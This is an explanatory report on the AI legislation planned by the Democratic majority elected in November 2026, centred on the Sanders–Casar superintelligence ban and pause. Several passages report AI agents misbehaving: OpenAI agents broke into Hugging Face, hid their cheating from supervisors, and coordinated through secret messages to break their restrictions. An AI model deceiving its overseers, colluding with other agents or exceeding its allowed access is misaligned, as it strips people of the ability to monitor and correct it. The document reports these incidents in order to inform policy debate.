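# The AI agenda of the Democratic Congress elected in November 2026

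## The election result and where AI stood in Congress before it

On 3 November 2026 the Democratic Party won control of both the US House of Representatives and the Senate. The Democrats take over in January 2027, while Donald Trump, a Republican, remains president for another two years. Many Democrats want to legislate on artificial intelligence, but the party has no agreed program. Some members want to keep the cost of data centers, the large computer halls that run AI, off household electricity bills. Some want outside experts to test the most capable models, or want the law to settle who pays when an AI product causes harm. Others, including Rep. Yassamin Ansari, want to halt the development of more advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

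By 4 December Democrats had won 260 of the 435 House seats, at least 87 more than the Republicans. Lee (2026) reported in *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* that no party had won a majority of that size since 1990, when Democrats took 267 seats. Louisiana will hold run-offs on 12 December for the two seats still open, according to Skinner (2026) in *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*. In the Senate, Democrats will have 56 of 100 seats, counting two independents who sit with them. They gained nine seats, the last of them in Alaska, where the Associated Press called the race for Mary Peltola on 17 November, according to Hanson (2026) in *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*.

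A House margin that large reduces the leverage of small groups within the party. Michele Swers, who teaches American government at Georgetown University, told Lee that such groups can "wield a lot of influence" when the majority is narrow. House Democrats have 42 more votes than the 218 they need to pass a bill if everyone votes. A handful of members, whether they want to halt AI development or are friendly to the industry, therefore cannot get their way by withholding their votes on other bills.

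The new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 and lasts two years. Any bill the outgoing Congress has not enacted by then lapses, however far it got. This applies to all the AI bills pending in 2026, including bipartisan ones. A member who still wants a bill must reintroduce it under a new number, and the committees start over. Reintroducing a bill is easy, but sponsors may rewrite it first, so the 2026 texts are only a guide to what Democrats will propose in 2027.

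### Terms in the bills and in the procedure

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The term has no fixed legal meaning. Each bill sets its own definition, so two bills on "frontier" AI may well cover different companies.

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence, means AI that exceeds human abilities across most tasks, though Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar's bill to ban it uses a broader definition. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered executive agencies to replace the term AI with "Super Intelligence", or "SI". Franzen (2026) pointed out in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that the order changed the government's vocabulary and did not establish that any current system had surpassed human intelligence. So a recent White House document about super intelligence may be about AI in general.

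A pause is a temporary legal halt to developing more advanced AI until federal safety rules exist. Companies could still build data centers during a pause. A data-center moratorium would temporarily halt that construction but let companies keep training new models in the data centers they already have. Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, so a weak federal AI law with a preemption clause could leave the country with fewer rules than before.

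The filibuster is the Senate practice that requires 60 votes to bring most bills to a final vote, so 56 senators are not enough. A veto is the president's refusal to sign a bill, and Congress can override it only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. A must-pass bill is one that Congress passes every year, such as the defense authorization or government funding. Members like to attach other measures to these bills because the president can't block the measures without vetoing the whole bill.

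A majority is enough, however, to run committees. The majority party supplies the chair of each committee, who largely decides which bills get a hearing and a vote. Committees can also issue subpoenas, which are legally binding orders to testify or hand over documents. In October, Democrats were in the minority and could only request information. That month, Rep. Zoe Lofgren of California and other senior Democrats on House committees asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and to report cases in which their AI tools had done things the designers did not intend (Reuters, in Claims Journal, *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress*, 2026).

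### What the Republican-led Congress did and declined to do

Republicans spent their two years in control promoting AI and mostly declined to restrict it. Reuters, in Claims Journal, reported that lawmakers passed no legislation to restrict aspects of the technology even as voters turned against the rapid building of data centers and the power they use. Much of the policy came from the executive branch. Franzen lists the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which promoted faster infrastructure permits, fewer regulatory obstacles and exports of American AI, and the Genesis Mission of November 2025, which directed the Energy Department to link the national laboratories' computers and data for AI-assisted research.

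The politics of AI began to shift in mid-2026, as several AI agents acted outside their instructions. Agents are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. One incident involved OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share AI models. By September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were using the incidents to argue for their bill, which would create a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems. In a letter asking the congressional leadership for a vote, they wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had been hacking into public websites and systems, and that nobody could still doubt the damage agents might do to the country's computer networks.

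In *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Solender (2026), who obtained the letter, gives much of the credit for the new mood to several current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who had gone public about a week earlier with fears about the existential risks of their own products. Solender reports that these warnings revived older bipartisan proposals, such as the bill by Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran to require a "kill switch" that a human can operate, and the broader FRONTIER Act of Reps. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. The warnings and the break-ins probably both mattered. The two senators understandably based their letter on the break-ins, since lawmakers can point to something that has already happened but would have to take a warning about the future on trust.

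Heads of AI companies had meanwhile begun to call for government oversight or a slowdown. In a post on 14 September, Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and he dismissed the prospect of AI taking over the world as a hoax. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress should "not smother American innovation" and signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before leaving for a six-week recess that would last until after the election.

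The administration settled on a voluntary agreement, the Accord on Super Intelligence, which the White House announced on 29 September. Under it, the companies promised to run their own safeguards, admit external auditors and have their boards oversee the work. Franzen cites reporting that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, started the discussions and circulated some of the language. The accord left room for later legislation, but it created no regulator and set out no consequences for a company that broke its promises. Opponents of a statute could now point to an alternative, which they had lacked two weeks before.

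### How far AI decided the election

Two days after the vote, Casey Newton of the technology newsletter Platformer argued that Democrats had won a mandate to rein in the leading AI developers and data centers. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarizes his argument. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated Gov. Greg Abbott after campaigning for an immediate moratorium on new data centers. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown defeated Sen. Jon Husted, whom he had called "the face of data centers." Voters in at least 38 jurisdictions approved local bans or restrictions on data centers. The industry's political spending achieved very little.

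The claim of a mandate can mean that AI won the election for the Democrats or, more modestly, that the people who elected them want AI regulated. There is good evidence for the more modest claim, especially a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters from the month before the election. The poll ran for six days ending on 5 October, starting the day after the White House announced its accord. International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) reports that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation of AI. It also reports that 57% of voters thought the Trump administration had not taken the risks seriously enough or at all, and 54% thought the same of Congress. When asked about threats to American workers, 84% named AI, more than named foreign competition for jobs (74%), large corporations (73%) or illegal immigration (60%).

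A fuller account in Chinese, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), adds that 62% worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future, and that 56% favored limits on building data centers, including 43% of Republicans. It gives no sample size. The August poll by the same partners, which Ipsos (2026) published in full, included 951 registered voters and had a margin of error of 3.3 points for that group. An error of about that size would not change the finding that majorities in both parties want stricter rules. In a separate October survey, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), two-thirds of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up six points since December 2025, and only 12% wanted less.

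There is much less evidence that people voted on AI regulation than that they wanted it, which weakens the case for a mandate. In explaining why voters punished Republicans, Newton put high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption ahead of AI, and treated discontent with the administration's embrace of the technology industry as another powerful factor. The August Ipsos poll gives a rough idea of how much these issues mattered. Asked for the most important problem facing the country, 22% of adults chose the economy, unemployment and jobs, 13% threats to democratic values, 11% corruption and 5% war and foreign conflicts. AI was not a listed answer, but only 7% chose "other", so very few people can have been so concerned about AI that they rejected every listed problem.

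In a September Navigator survey that did offer AI as an answer, only 16% named it as a policy priority (Boudreau 2026, *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*). That was more than double the share in December but still far below the shares for the cost of living and jobs. Boudreau also found that many Americans trust neither party to handle AI and data centers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had just elected one of them to do so. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, commented on the October poll that AI was not most Americans' chief concern and should not be.

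The timing is also evidence against the strong claim, though weaker evidence. In August, 41% of registered voters said they would vote for the Democrat in their district and 35% for the Republican, which is 54% to 46% among those who chose between the two. In November, the Democrats took about 57% of the two-party House vote. Polling error could account for most of that gap, so much of the Democratic lead seems to predate the September warnings and what followed. But it may not predate the agent incidents, and people were angry about data centers well before August.

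The winning campaigns varied widely. On the same Texas ballot as Hinojosa, James Talarico won a Senate seat campaigning mainly on everyday costs and the influence of wealthy donors, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026). Peltola ran in Alaska on prices, and in the final debate she spoke of village households paying $1,500 a month for electricity. Hanson does not mention data centers in describing that race. Franzen concluded from the Senate gains, which came in very different states and with very different candidates, that there was no single Democratic mandate on AI.

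A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Newton judged that the pro-AI super PACs and Elon Musk got almost nothing for their spending. Newsroom America puts the spending at nearly half a billion dollars, but its wording leaves unclear whether Musk spent all of it or the total includes the super PACs' spending. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, personally gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC aligned with Trump.

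These losses are weak evidence of how voters felt about AI. In a year when Republicans lost Senate seats in Kansas and Mississippi, money spent on Republicans was going to do badly whatever the donors cared about. The sum is also less overwhelming than it sounds, given that advertising in the Texas Senate race alone, including the primary, came to nearly $590 million. The spending also failed to deter the winners from taking up AI, which is more significant than the losses.

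The rival explanations also overlap. Someone who blames a data center for a higher power bill is complaining about both prices and AI, but a pollster will probably record the complaint about prices. Similarly, a worker who fears losing their job to software may answer "economy, unemployment, and jobs". The 16% figure may therefore somewhat understate AI's part in the result. AI was still most likely a secondary factor, and it mattered mainly through concerns about household costs and jobs. Democrats can fairly claim that the public wants AI regulated, but not that voters chose among the bills.

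The Democrats' first plans fit that reading fairly well. On 6 November, three days after the election, Reuters reported (via Claims Journal) that Democrats intended to introduce legislation to keep data centers from driving up consumers' power bills, require independent tests of the most advanced AI, and settle when a company is liable for harm its AI products cause. Sen. Chuck Schumer of New York, whom colleagues expect to become majority leader, named the first as a priority for 2027. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and one of the party's leading voices on AI, plans to pursue the other two. Reuters considered any such bill unlikely to become law while Trump is president, but Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, thought the chances "much higher than people anticipate", because a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. The plans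 Reuters reported did not include a pause on AI development.

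## Ansari's call for a pause and the bill to ban superintelligence

Rep. Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on 4 November 2026, the day after the election and two days before Reuters described those plans. She wrote on X that the "top of the Democratic agenda on day 1" should be a ban on superintelligence, a pause in the development of advanced AI, and rules for an industry she called "out of control". Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reproduces the post.

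Ansari named no bill, but the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act already covers all three demands. It would permanently outlaw superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department to write the rules. Sanders, an independent from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the bill on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September. By then, progressives were calling the ban a top priority for Congress, Wu (2026) reported in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*.

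### Ansari's record on AI

Ansari has represented Arizona's third district, in Phoenix, since January 2025. Her early work on AI addressed specific misuses. In April 2025 she cosponsored a request for documents on how the US DOGE Service, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, was using AI, according to LegiPlex's *Yassamin Ansari Authored & Sponsored Legislation*. That summer she introduced a bill against using AI to impersonate federal officials, according to her office's *Rep. Ansari Introduces AI Impersonation Prevention Act to Safeguard National Security* (2025).

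In April 2026 Ansari attended a House Oversight roundtable on AI, where Republican Eli Crane asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". She raised AI's use in the war with Iran, its energy use and its effect on the climate, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an account posted by the Office of Rep. Dave Min.

By August she was also pressing Congress about loss of control. On 10 August she and 18 other members signed a letter to Speaker Johnson, in which Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked for immediate open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. The letter focused on AI models that had broken out of their tests and hacked other organizations. In September Ansari circulated her own letter, urging Trump to lead an international effort on a framework to guide AI's development, which Gold (2026) reported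 in *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules*. Guiding development is much milder than pausing it, but a member who wants colleagues to sign a letter usually asks for less than she would on her own. Her views may therefore have changed less between September and November than the two texts suggest.

Ansari is not known to have cosponsored the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. This is weak evidence of her opinion, because the bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it and the House was about to leave for its long recess. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists 15 sponsors of the House bill to halt data-center construction, and she is not among them either. The sponsors of the superintelligence bill will have to reintroduce it in January, and she could cosponsor it then.

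### What the bill would do

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's official summary of their bill, defines artificial superintelligence in two ways. The bill would ban the development or deployment of a system that meets either definition. The first covers a system whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" over a wide range of fields or tasks, or one that "can easily be modified to exhibit" such abilities. The second covers a system that could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. A system could meet the first definition by being good at office work and law exams, even if it had no ability or tendency to threaten anyone.

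The bill would also cover some systems that meet neither test. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar highlighted a ban on AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify its own functions.

Alongside the permanent ban, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is operating and has set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, describes this regulator as a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. The department, advised by a board of outside experts, would monitor frontier models at every stage of their existence. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as evading shutdown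 commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

A licensing system would, in effect, replace the pause when it ended. Companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing a model and get its approval before releasing the model to the public.

Anyone who tried to violate or get around the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that the government dissolves the company or revokes its charter, though the summary does not define the term. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could not treat dissolution as a cost of doing business, as it might a fine.

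The bill would also make it US policy to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, through international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. The new department would work with the State Department on the agreements. The domestic ban and pause would take effect even if no agreements had been reached.

### Whether current models already meet the definition

In a post on X quoted in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, Sanders described superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human", able to operate beyond human control. The first test in his bill is much easier to meet, because a system only has to match human performance across a broad range of tasks.

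Two of the most capable public models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, came out in November 2026, after the sponsors had written the summary. There is a serious case that both models are already illegal under that summary. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that Fable scored 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic disciplines. The best score was 8% when Phan and colleagues introduced the exam in early 2025. No single person is an expert in all of its subjects, so the model probably outperforms any individual on this kind of question.

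Exams arguably reward knowledge more than reasoning. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning better, since it puts a model in unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules it has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of the environments and the leading models scored under 1%. By November Astra had scored 100%, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and on the standard setup Astra scored 70.3%. The lower score may be a fairer measure of the model alone. The higher one arguably counts under the bill, because the definition includes whatever a system "can easily be modified to exhibit", and changing the test setup is a very easy modification.

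The best evidence on the other side is *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. None met that standard on any task. Astra averaged 65% and Fable 82%. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor on one task, analyzing a data center.

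Epoch's result is good evidence that a high benchmark score does not make a model a competent employee. It is weaker evidence that the models fall outside the definition. The tasks came from one organization that hires skilled researchers, and the summary compares AI with "human" performance, not specialist performance. A system can also fall short at some work and still match people across a broad range of other work, so the failure of six models at Epoch's own tasks cannot show that the range in which Astra and Fable match people is narrow enough to put them outside the definition.

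The answer depends on which human the law uses as its standard. If it is an ordinary adult at a computer, both models very likely qualify. If it is a competent professional doing a whole job, Epoch's tests suggest that neither does yet, although Fable is not far off. If it is the best person in every field, as in Sanders's post, the same tests suggest that neither is close. The summary does not specify a standard, but an ordinary adult seems the most natural reading. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released an earlier Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that equals human reasoning. A ban on AI that *matches* people would cover artificial general intelligence as well as superintelligence, so Brockman's claim would bring OpenAI's products within reach of the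 ban.

If a model met the bill's definition, nobody could offer it to customers, and the new department would supervise its destruction. The sponsors almost certainly do not intend this for current products, since Casar has told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems.

Sanders and Casar may have dropped the word "match" from the definition between 3 and 23 September. The Associated Press received the bill before other outlets, and its report, ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), describes the definition as covering a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". That could equally be a loose paraphrase, because Sanders's own press release of 3 September uses "surpass human intelligence" while the summary it links to uses "match or exceed". Deleting "match or" would help, but the law would still have to specify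 whom the system must exceed.

The second test is harder to apply, because nobody can safely check whether a system could disempower humanity by letting it try. No public evidence suggests that Astra or Fable could. "Undermining" a government is vaguer, and could cover anything from hacking an agency to spreading effective propaganda. Inspectors can measure the listed precursors, but existing systems already show some of them. According to Axios, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July tried to hide their cheating from the people supervising them. If the capacity to deceive humans is enough for a ban, the precursor clause may cover more models than the definition of superintelligence does.

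### What the pause would stop

The pause would stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others from training more capable successors to their present models. People could keep using models already on sale unless the permanent ban covered them. Software that does one thing, such as predicting protein shapes, would probably be unaffected.

Much AI development falls between those cases. Companies keep training a model after its first release, which often improves it greatly. They also connect existing models to new tools or run many copies as a team, which can make the system more capable without changing the model. The summary refers only to "advanced AI development" and gives no threshold, such as an amount of computing power, and no minimum length for the pause. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *AI Data Center Moratorium*, the text of his bill to halt construction, quotes an earlier, more exact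 call for AI companies to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months.

The pause would end once the department had its rules and review process in place, and how long that took would depend heavily on the president. The department would need staff, money and a secretary, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. A president who disliked the law could choose a secretary friendly to the industry, who would issue minimal rules within months and so end the pause. Failing to set up the department would instead prolong the pause. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he opposes a "globalist scheme to control" AI, so a quick end to the pause seems more likely if the bill were to become law before 2029. Sponsors who want the pause to be effective would do better to write minimum standards into the statute than to leave them all to the department.

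Roll Call describes a final approval before public deployment, but the July break-in happened while OpenAI was testing its agents, before that approval would have been due. Only the bill's requirement to submit plans before development and the department's power to monitor models throughout could have caught it. These provisions may be more useful than the ban.

### The case for the bill

Sanders and Casar argue mainly that the companies are already losing control of their systems. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sanders's office, cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had hacked into other companies' systems. It focuses on the OpenAI case, in which more than 1,000 agents found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and coordinated to break the restrictions on them. Investigators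 found a message in which one agent wrote, "We should obey collective." OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice the activity. Casar and colleagues add in their August letter that Anthropic had failed for months to detect three incidents of its own.

These incidents show that leading companies cannot reliably contain or even observe the agents they have built. They do not show that AI is about to overthrow anyone, since the agents were not superintelligent in any usual sense, and Axios reports that OpenAI's were looking for answers to an assignment. But if it takes two weeks to notice today's agents, it is reasonable to worry about more capable ones, which would presumably be better at hiding. This supports the pause and the monitoring more directly than it supports a permanent ban.

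Sanders's office also quotes the companies' own promises. In 2025 Meta said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their technology went beyond what they could operate safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. On this view, the bill only holds the companies to what they have said. But each company decides for itself whether the condition has been met, while its competitors keep going. A law would apply to all of them at once, at least in the United States. Casar similarly told reporters that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry."

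Several people who build these systems endorse the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety research at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could be either a great success or a disaster, and said in a statement quoted by ABC News that "we shouldn't be playing such games." Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind and was speaking in a personal capacity, thinks the current path will most likely end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Their support is more telling because both have a professional interest in AI going ahead. But a few signatures are weak evidence of what most of their colleagues believe, and neither supporter really argues for a permanent ban. Cerón Uribe accepts that superintelligence might turn out very well, and Scholz called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

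Sanders compares the possible harm to the Chernobyl disaster or a global pandemic. People can find the argument persuasive even if they think such an outcome is unlikely. If a mistake could be irreversible but a delay could be undone, it makes sense to accept some loss from delay. The bill's critics dispute how much loss is acceptable.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that the United States might stop while China does not. Trump expressed the view behind it in September when he said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins." In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist who is usually a harsh critic of the AI companies, opposes the bill because its ban is permanent and unilateral. He accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, and wants a federal AI agency.

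Casar's answer, in an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, was to combine a ban with international agreements like those of the Cold War. Other Democrats have asked for an agreement without committing the United States to stop first. In September, seventeen Democratic senators urged Trump to seek common testing rules with President Xi Jinping and to consider a mutual pause, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* describes their aim as a formal agreement between the two countries. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) had reported the week before that each government saw the other as the obstacle.

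The Cold War is a mixed precedent for going first. The best-known nuclear weapons treaties limited both superpowers at once. But President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, and an international treaty banning them followed in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly ran a large biological weapons program. Going first can therefore help produce an agreement, but it does not make the other side comply. Inspectors would also find it harder to check what a data center is computing than to count missiles.

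How much ground the United States would lose to China by pausing alone depends on the length of the pause and the size of the American lead. A six-month pause would use up half of a one-year lead, but if the lead were three months, China would move ahead. Trump's claim that the country leads China "by a lot" supports the view that it can wait. But the bill sets no maximum length, so its sponsors cannot promise that the pause would end before China caught up. The export controls named in the bill could slow Chinese developers in the meantime. The objection that China would catch up is strong against a long pause by one country, and much weaker against a short one or a pause that China matches.

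A second objection is that people would lose benefits from AI. Even people who are frightened of AI often hope it will cure diseases. Casar shares that hope and replies that much of AI would continue, including work that could lead to "medical breakthroughs". This is a fair reply for the pause, since doctors and scientists would keep the tools they have and would only get improvements later. But if a better model would have found a drug two years earlier, some patients will die waiting for it.

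The reply is less convincing for the permanent ban. It assumes that specialized systems can deliver most of the benefits, and nobody knows whether they can. The sponsors could have chosen a ban that would end once certain conditions were met. Sanders's data-center bill quotes a call by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and "strong public buy-in". The Sanders–Casar ban is permanent only in that it has no expiry date, and a later Congress could repeal it. But if the law set conditions, researchers would know what they had to demonstrate, and critics such as Marcus would have less to object to.

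The bill's definition is also broad. If a prosecutor could plausibly bring a case over a chatbot already in use, companies cannot tell what is legal. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, and a 20-year sentence would give judges good reason to look closely. Under the bill, the department and its scientific advisers could partly solve this by turning the general words into specific tests, as regulators do in other industries. That works well for licensing but less well for a crime, which Congress is supposed to define itself, and nobody could clarify the definition until the department existed. As the summary stands, this is the most damaging objection to the bill, though probably also the easiest to fix, by specifying the human standard and the range of tasks.

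Other critics think the whole subject is a distraction. Axios notes the argument that talk of an AI apocalypse is hype for the industry, and that lawmakers should attend to harms on a human scale. The two concerns are compatible, though. The August letter that Ansari signed warned of hacked hospitals and banks, and of millions of lost jobs. Still, a committee's time is limited, and putting a pause at the top of the agenda leaves less time for other issues.

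Some people who want Congress to act would start with smaller steps. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has since proposed legislation to slow the development of advanced AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported on 1 December that AI safety experts thought his plan would still allow dangerous progress. Casar responded that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." That sentence describes his worry better than the first test in his bill does, because the test measures how capable a system is, not whether anyone can control it.

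## How far the Democratic Party supports a pause or a ban

Three of the 56 senators who will sit with the Democrats from January have publicly called for a pause on AI development: Sanders, Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, and Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's other seat in November. So have two of the at least 260 House Democrats, Casar and Ansari. Other members may have done the same with less publicity. Even so, only a small part of the party openly supports a pause, and open opposition is also rare. Most prominent Democrats talk about electricity bills, safety tests or China when reporters ask them about AI.

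### Sponsors and signatures

The usual measure of support for a bill is its number of cosponsors, the members who formally add their names to it. That number is not yet very informative for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, because members had little time to join before the recess. Neither Roll Call nor the Associated Press report on the launch, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), names any sponsors besides Sanders and one House Democrat, out of the 47 senators who then sat with the Democrats and about 215 House Democrats. The first informative count will come when the sponsors reintroduce the bill.

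Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, which has nearly 100 members, but his sponsorship of the bill does not commit the caucus to it. Even if every member signed on, the bill would have the support of well under half of the new House majority. Casar has not claimed that the party is behind him. Earlier in 2026 he said that Democrats were "in the wilderness" on AI and should become "AI populists", according to *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026).

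Two other lists of names give some indication of support. The House bill to halt data-center construction had eight cosponsors when Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced it on 24 June, according to GovInfo, the federal government's site for official documents. LegiScan later listed 15 sponsors in all. Seventeen Democratic senators signed the September letter urging Trump to seek common testing rules with China and to consider a mutual pause.

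| What Democrats put their names to in 2026 | Known names | Share of the party in that chamber |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence and pause, Senate | 1 | 2% |
| Ban on superintelligence and pause, House | 1 | under 1% |
| Halt to data-center construction, House | 15 | 7% |
| Letter asking Trump to consider a mutual pause with China, Senate | 17 | 36% |

The letter is the best evidence that interest in some kind of pause extends beyond the party's left. Sen. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee and its likely chair, helped lead the letter. But signing it was a small commitment, because it only urged a Republican president to consider a pause that would happen if China paused too. A senator could sign and still firmly oppose a unilateral American pause. The data-center bill is a better guide to how many Democrats will put a halt of any kind into law. 93% of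 House Democrats did not cosponsor it, even though its sponsors had months to recruit and it would let AI companies go on training models.

In September, some House Democrats called on Speaker Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. "Safeguards" could mean almost any of the bills then pending, so the call does not show that these Democrats wanted a pause.

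### Leaders, likely chairs and the moderate alternative

Schumer's stated priority is electricity bills, and none of the plans that Reuters described after the election would require a company to stop training a model. Independent testing comes closest, since a model that failed could be held back, but a company whose model passed could continue. Schumer may oppose a pause, or he may think that nothing like it can become law under Trump, and these first plans don't show which.

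Lofgren, who hopes to chair the House Science Committee, told Reuters that the party would pursue "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation". *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation* (Wilkins, 2026) also quotes the remark. Halting the training of better models would hardly foster innovation in AI, so the remark probably counts against a pause. But politicians often say such things about new technologies, and she wasn't answering a question about a pause. She also had a reason to sound reassuring that week. Wilkins links fears of the coming regulation to a sell-off in AI chip stocks and the largest one-day loss in the history of the Nasdaq Composite, a stock index dominated by technology companies. If investors reacted like that to plans on electricity and liability, party leaders will expect a worse reaction to a pause.

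Rep. George Whitesides of California has argued more strongly than Lofgren for a middle course. In December he, fellow Democrat Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas were launching a House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group of members seeking to build support for rules on the most serious risks. Whitesides said Washington too often presents "a false choice" between doing nothing and banning AI altogether, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*. He wants "smart, targeted solutions" instead.

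This does not answer Sanders and Casar, because they do not propose to ban AI altogether. Casar would say that a ban on superintelligence *is* targeted. It is more useful as a sign of where votes might go. Democrats who are worried about AI but unwilling to support a halt can now join a group that includes a Republican, and can oppose the ban without seeming complacent.

### What the presidential contenders said in August

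The fullest record of how Democrats reacted to the idea of a halt is Axios's *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, from 23 August, before Sanders and Casar announced their bill. Axios asked nearly 20 Democrats who might run for president in 2028 whether they supported Sanders's call for the heads of AI companies to "stop building machines that humans cannot control." None embraced his proposal, and almost none criticized it. About half did not reply, including former Vice President Kamala Harris, California governor Gavin Newsom and former Transportation Secretary Pete Buttigieg.

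Axios counted only one direct answer, from Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, who said, "A pause is fine — but then what?" He may have been talking about data centers rather than AI development, since Axios had also asked about a moratorium on them. His reply makes much more sense as an answer to that question, because he went on to say that the time should go into a plan for America's energy needs, with faster permits and technology companies paying for upgrades to the grid.

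The others who responded mostly changed the subject. The offices of Sens. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland and Cory Booker of New Jersey pointed to a bill that would make data centers cover their own energy costs. Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff mentioned her data-center bill and declined to comment on halting the technology. Rep. Ro Khanna of California, another progressive, said that AI must develop in line with the principles of Pope Leo's first encyclical. Sen. Chris Murphy of Connecticut seemed the most hostile to the industry. His office sent a post in which he dismissed talk of ethical AI as "just whitewash", but that doesn't show whether he supports a pause.

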